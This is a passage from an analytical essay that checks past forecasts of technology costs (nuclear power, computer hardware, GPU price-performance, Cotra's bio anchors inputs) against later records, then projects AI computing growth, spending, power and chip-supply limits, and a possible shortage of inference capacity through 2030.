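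Nuclear power did worse than coal. It entered commercial use in 1956, two years before solar cells were first put to practical use, on a satellite. Farmer and Lafond calculate that the price of solar modules fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013, while the cost of electricity from new American nuclear plants rose two- or threefold. For several decades, expert forecasts of US nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three.

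The interaction model offers part of an explanation. A nuclear plant handles a great deal of power, its parts depend heavily on one another, and companies build few plants compared with the number of solar panels a factory makes in a day. These factors would slow improvement but wouldn't raise costs, so something else must have added to them, as pollution controls did for coal plants after 1970. Stricter safety requirements are an obvious candidate, but total costs alone don't show how much they contributed. Neither Wright's law nor the generalized Moore's law includes such additions, so a forecaster using either has to judge separately whether new requirements are likely.

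## How forecasts of computing for AI have fared

Anyone can check the solar forecasts because the researchers gave dates and ranges. Several published forecasts of computing also gave dates, and the oldest considered here is nearly thirty years old.

### A forecast for 2047

In *The Revolution Yet to Happen*, Microsoft researchers Bell and Gray (1997) put the growth of processor speed, storage capacity and transmission rates at 60% a year each, a rate they called Moore's law. If that rate lasted, the computers of 2047 would be 10 billion times as powerful as those of 1997. They also gave a forecast they considered safe, a 100,000-fold increase, which requires growth of only 26% a year.

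Bell and Gray's safe forecast of 26% growth a year has held up much better than the 60% forecast. Hampton estimated that the cost of computation had fallen about 100- to 300-fold since 2000. Over the 22 years to 2022, growth of 26% a year gives a 160-fold gain, and growth of 60% a year gives a 31,000-fold gain. The comparison is loose because Bell and Gray forecast the power of a computer rather than computing power per dollar, and the two match only if people keep spending about the same on a machine.

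Some of their more specific forecasts are also due.

| Quantity | Forecast | Later record |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of one memory chip | 8 gigabytes by 2010 | Roughly 0.6 gigabytes |
| Speed of a computer | 100 trillion operations a second by about 2030 | A single AI chip passed this by 2024, but ordinary processors are far below it |
| Speed of a local network link | Doubling every three years from 1 Gb/s in 1997, or about 650 Gb/s by 2025 | 600 Gb/s on Amazon's best processor-focused servers |

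The memory forecast came from an industry roadmap that assumed growth of 60% a year until 2010. The 0.6-gigabyte figure is an estimate that starts from the 64-megabit chip of 1996 and applies the slower growth that Rieber and Muehlhauser recorded.

The network forecast did well because Bell and Gray used a slower rate than their headline 60% a year, which would have put a link at about 500,000 Gb/s by 2025. They had noticed that local networks were getting only ten times as fast each decade, or doubling about every three years. The close match is partly luck, though, since the same Amazon servers had 10 Gb/s links in 2015, when the three-year doubling implies 64.

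Whether the speed forecast has been met depends on what counts as an operation. Bell and Gray calculated how fast a computer must be to draw the film *Toy Story* in real time. Each frame had taken seven hours on a machine that ran 165 million instructions a second, so drawing 24 frames a second would take a machine about 600,000 times as fast, running about 100 trillion instructions a second. Nvidia's GB200, which went on sale in late 2024, does 10,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, equivalent to about 2,500 trillion on 16-bit ones. That exceeds both the *Toy Story* figure and the 1,000 trillion that Bell and Gray estimated for the human brain and thought computers might reach by 2047. But they were counting general-purpose instructions. A 32-core processor running at 4 GHz would have to finish about 780 instructions per core in every clock cycle to reach 100 trillion a second,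 and ordinary cores finish only a few. They also imagined that a person could wear the machine that matched the brain, whereas AI chips cost tens of thousands of dollars each.

In 1975 Bell predicted that a $1 million shared computer with eight megabytes of memory would cost $8,000 in 1997, and he later judged the prediction accurate. It implied that the price would fall 20% a year, which was his rule for whole computers. He thought whole computers got cheaper much more slowly than chips because of the fixed costs of packaging and distribution.

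### Trends in the price of graphics chips

Forecasters interested in AI later turned to graphics chips. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that computing per dollar had risen tenfold about every four years for 25 years, and that people often used this trend to predict when the hardware for a machine mind would become cheap. But its *Recent trend in the cost of computing* put the recent pace at tenfold every 10 to 16 years, with no sign of further slowing between 2011 and 2017.

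AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020) reports that the price of a given computing speed on one set of graphics chips fell at a rate of tenfold every 17 years for 32-bit arithmetic, every 10 years for 16-bit arithmetic, and every 5 years for 16-bit "fused multiply-add", an instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third in one step. Most AI arithmetic is of this last kind.

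Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* followed in 2022 and covered 470 chips. The claims it tested included Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, under which graphics chips get 25 times as fast every five years.

| Trend | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts (2017), cheapest hardware, 32-bit | 15–26% | 3.0–4.8 years |
| AI Impacts (2020), 32-bit | 15% | 5.1 years |
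| AI Impacts (2020), 16-bit | 26% | 3.0 years |
| AI Impacts (2020), 16-bit multiply-add | 58% | 1.5 years |
| Epoch AI (2022), all 470 chips | 33% | 2.5 years |
| Epoch AI (2022), 26 chips common in AI research | 40% | 2.1 years |
| Huang's law (speed only, not per dollar) | 90% | 1.1 years |
| Epoch AI (2026), AI chips sold 2023–2025 | 49% | 1.7 years |

The last row is the later record, which weights each chip by what buyers spent on it. The 2022 estimate for AI chips came closest to it. The estimate's interval, a doubling time of 1.5 to 3.1 years, includes the later figure, but it is wide because the estimate used only 26 chips. Del Sozzo and colleagues found almost the same growth, 41% a year, in 16-bit speed per dollar for Nvidia's data-centre chips, though their data go back to 2007 and so overlap with the period behind the earlier estimates.

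Extending the old trend from 2017 would have implied a 100-fold gain in computing per dollar by 2025. Extending the slower trend that AI Impacts had just measured would have implied a three- to sixfold gain. The actual gain for Nvidia's leading AI chips was about 25-fold. The slower trend was too low mainly because it tracked 32-bit arithmetic, while chipmakers put their effort into the lower-precision arithmetic that AI uses.

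### The price assumption in Cotra's forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a long report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI that changes the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. She estimated how much computing it would take to train such a system with 2020 methods, partly by comparison with the human brain. Then she forecast when someone could afford it:

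affordable computing = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

Cotra assumed that the price of an operation would halve every 2.5 years from 2025, or 32% annual growth in operations per dollar. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* describes this as a compromise between recent trends, which were slower and probably reflected diminishing returns, and an older, faster trend that had lasted through several changes of hardware. Cotra also expected a one-off gain from chips designed for AI, which could cut the cost of moving data and use 8-bit numbers. She called the price forecast the least robust in her report and trusted it only until about 2040.

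*A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objected to the report's assumption that the cost of computing would halve every 2.5 years for the next half-century, and predicted slower progress.

It is too early to judge the 2.5-year rate, which formally starts in 2025, but the starting point can already be checked, and she revised it in 2022.

| Forecast | Operations per dollar (billion billion) | Year |
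|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 0.4 | 2025 |
| Cotra, revised in 2022 | 3.8 | 2025 |
| Superforecasters' median, 2022 | 0.7 | 2024 |
| From Epoch AI's chip sales data | 2.8–5.5 | End of 2025 |

The last row assumes that a chip runs for four years at half its peak speed for 16-bit calculations. The higher figure counts only the chip's price, and the lower assumes that the rest of the server, the power and the cooling double the cost.

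Cotra's revised figure falls inside that range, but her original one was 7 to 14 times too low. Hadshar lists three corrections. Cotra's reference chip was out of date, and a newer one was two to three times as powerful. She had used public rental prices, while big companies paid a half to a third as much. Chips in use were also running at about half their peak speed, not the third she had assumed. Together these corrections give a factor of 6 to 13.5, and her revision was 9.5-fold. At a doubling every 2.5 years, that is eight years of progress. Her error in the current price threw her forecast off by more than any plausible error in the rate would have over the same few years.

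Superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, answered similar questions in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Their median answers imply that the price of computing halves every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Over 25 years, that would increase computing per dollar 69-fold, compared with 1,024-fold at Cotra's rate. They were forecasting retail prices, which explains much of their lower starting point for computing per dollar, but some also worked from old data and predicted future prices higher than those already available. Hadshar notes that by 2023 Epoch AI's estimate of operations per dollar was already outside the range of their forecasts for 2024.

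The superforecasters did worse on spending. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, but Epoch AI estimates that a company spent more than that on a run in 2023. When Hadshar put the superforecasters' figures into Cotra's model, the median date for transformative AI moved from 2050 to about 2090, mostly because they forecast lower spending.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, judges that Cotra's forecasts of price and spending were close but that her forecast for algorithms, her main error, was far too low. She expected algorithmic efficiency to grow about 30% a year, but it tripled each year. Effective computing, which combines all the factors, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, and algorithms account for about three-quarters of that gap on a logarithmic scale. Her estimate for algorithms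 rested largely on one study of how much less computing it took each year to match a 2012 image classifier. The retrospective argues that this task was easy by then and that researchers had already found the large savings. Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model.

### Where the growth in AI computing came from

Forecasts of the total amount of AI computing are newer, and so is the data. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) covers more than 500 systems and finds that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months from 2019 to 2025, as companies installed more and better chips. The dataset includes only 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity.

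The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is a broader measure. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that it had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, also a doubling every nine months, after growing about sixfold in 2023. Epoch AI found some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. They may only reflect a gap between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next generation, Rubin, by the quarter ending in July 2026.

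In January 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gave a doubling time of seven months for total capacity. This can be consistent with slower growth in yearly additions, because a total grows faster than additions for a while after the additions have surged. Suppose the world adds 1 unit of computing in the first year, 6 in the second, 15 in the third and 37.5 in the fourth. Additions grow 2.5-fold in each of the last two years, but the total goes from 7 to 22 to 59.5, which is 3.1-fold and then 2.7-fold growth. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts total capacity in January 2026 at more than 15 million times that of one H100 chip.

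Dividing growth in computing by growth in performance per dollar leaves growth in spending:

2.5 ÷ 1.49 = 1.7

Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 suggests that spending on AI chips grew about 1.7-fold a year. The two rates aren't fully comparable, because the 2.5 covers 2024 to mid-2026, while the 1.49 covers 2023 to 2025, is adjusted for inflation and includes only chips with a known price. Epoch AI's quarterly spending figures allow a direct check over matching periods.

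| Yearly growth | First quarter of 2023 to first quarter of 2024 | First quarter of 2024 to last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing sold per quarter | 6.1-fold | 2.9-fold |
| Spending | 5.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Performance per dollar | 1.03-fold | 1.7-fold |

Higher spending therefore accounted for nearly all the growth in 2023, and the two factors contributed about equally afterwards. The 2.9 is above the 2.5 for the longer period, so growth must have been slower in 2026 than in the two years before. A forecaster in early 2024 would have been wrong to credit the boom to better chips, and a forecast that spending would keep growing sixfold would have been much too high for 2025.

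### Five years ahead

The table shows how much more computing a laboratory could buy in 2030 than in 2025 if it spent the same amount on AI chips, after inflation. It also shows how much computing the world would add in a year if recent growth in sales continued.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Gain after five years |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget, superforecasters' rate | 18% | 2.3-fold |
| Fixed budget, Cotra's rate | 32% | 4.0-fold |
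| Fixed budget, two-year doubling | 41% | 5.7-fold |
| Fixed budget, Epoch AI's measured rate | 49% | 7.3-fold |
| Annual additions, if 2.5-fold growth continues | 150% | 98-fold |

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the measured rate is 36% to 66%, which gives a range of 4.7 to 12.6 around the 7.3. This range leaves out future shocks, which added a great deal of error in the tests on other industries, so it is not a forecast interval. The fixed-budget rows still fall within a factor of about three of each other, which is close enough for many plans.

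The 98-fold figure is much less reliable, because it requires spending to rise 13-fold as well. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025. Thirteen times that is about $800 billion a quarter, or $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of US economic output in 2025. If spending instead grew at its recent pace for two years and then levelled off, annual additions would rise 21-fold.

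Money is the first obstacle to further growth in computing. The largest cloud companies' capital investments rose from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which projects more than $1 trillion for 2027. These companies are on course to invest more than their operations bring in by the end of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. After that, further growth has to be funded by borrowing, new investors or much higher revenue. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

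Power is harder to add quickly. The Decoder reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips required over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses. If 6 of those gigawatts were added in 2025 and computing per watt doubles every two years, a 98-fold rise in annual additions of computing capacity would require about 100 gigawatts of new power in 2030 alone, roughly twenty times New York City's use. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Another five years at that pace would raise it 64-fold, to several times the power that all the world's AI chips used at the start of 2026.

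Chip supply has a ceiling of its own. TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that it planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026 while customers asked for more. From the factory's side,

computing added = computing per unit of chip area × area of advanced chips made × share that goes to AI

If AI uses a fifth of advanced chip production and its share grows by half every year, it will use all of it within four years. Growth in AI computing then has to come from better chips and new factories.

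Short-term forecasts are more reliable because much of the spending is already under way. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. In February 2026 it projected capital investment of $155.1 billion for the first quarter, and the actual figure was less than 1% higher.

### When demand grows faster than supply

These projections concern how much computing buyers can get for their money, assuming that sellers have enough. Emberson and Sevilla examined that assumption in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, published in May 2026. They estimated how many tokens a second the world could produce if every GB200 and GB300 chip sold by the end of 2025 ran Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model. They assumed that each stage of the work takes as long as its arithmetic or its data movement, whichever is slower. They then adjusted the results to match 111 real test runs,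 in which the chips reached about 65% of peak arithmetic speed and 30% of peak memory speed.

The estimate ranged from 500 million to 20 billion output tokens a second, depending mostly on the amount of text in each request. Capacity grows about 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is much harder to measure. Google's token traffic, and one estimate for all providers, had each grown about tenfold in a year. For the level of demand, Emberson and Sevilla took reports of how many tokens Meta's staff used and how much some Apple engineers may spend. If every software engineer who uses AI daily did the same, together they would need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second. The time until demand catches up is

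years = ln(capacity ÷ demand) ÷ ln(10 ÷ 3.4)

| Tokens read per 1,000 written | Capacity (tokens written per second) | Low demand catches up | High demand catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion | After 4.3 years | After 1.5 years |
| 25,000 | 6 billion | After 3.2 years | After 5 months |
| 128,000 | 0.5 billion | After 10 months | Already 8 times capacity |

Years are counted from the end of 2025. A shortage of computing capacity looks likely soon for long coding sessions, in which the model rereads a great deal of text, but is much less certain for ordinary questions. The capacity figures cover only about 40% of the world's AI computing, but they assume that none of those chips are busy training models, so the two errors partly cancel.

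The tenfold growth is the weakest number. Some of it happened because tokens got cheaper. Emberson and Sevilla's examples include GPT-4o, which cost a quarter to a sixth as much as GPT-4 had at launch. Usage would probably grow more slowly if prices stopped falling. Nobody knows how much of the traffic goes to small models that need far less computing per token.

If demand at current prices exceeds capacity, how much the price rises depends on how sharply customers cut their use in response. Suppose demand reaches twice what the chips can supply. If each 1% rise in price cuts use by 1%, the price must double, but if it cuts use by 2%, a 41% increase is enough. Emberson and Sevilla expect prices to rise for the largest models, which programmers and others with valuable work will pay for, while everyday users move to smaller ones. Those users may not lose much, because small models soon match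 what the best models could do a year or so earlier.

As with cloud servers, price lists may not show a shortage. Most subscriptions have kept the same price, though companies have added more expensive plans. Anthropic has responded to heavy demand by cutting customers' limits at peak hours and rewarding use at quieter times. When a $20 monthly subscription provides fewer answers, the price per answer rises, but an index of posted prices doesn't record the increase.
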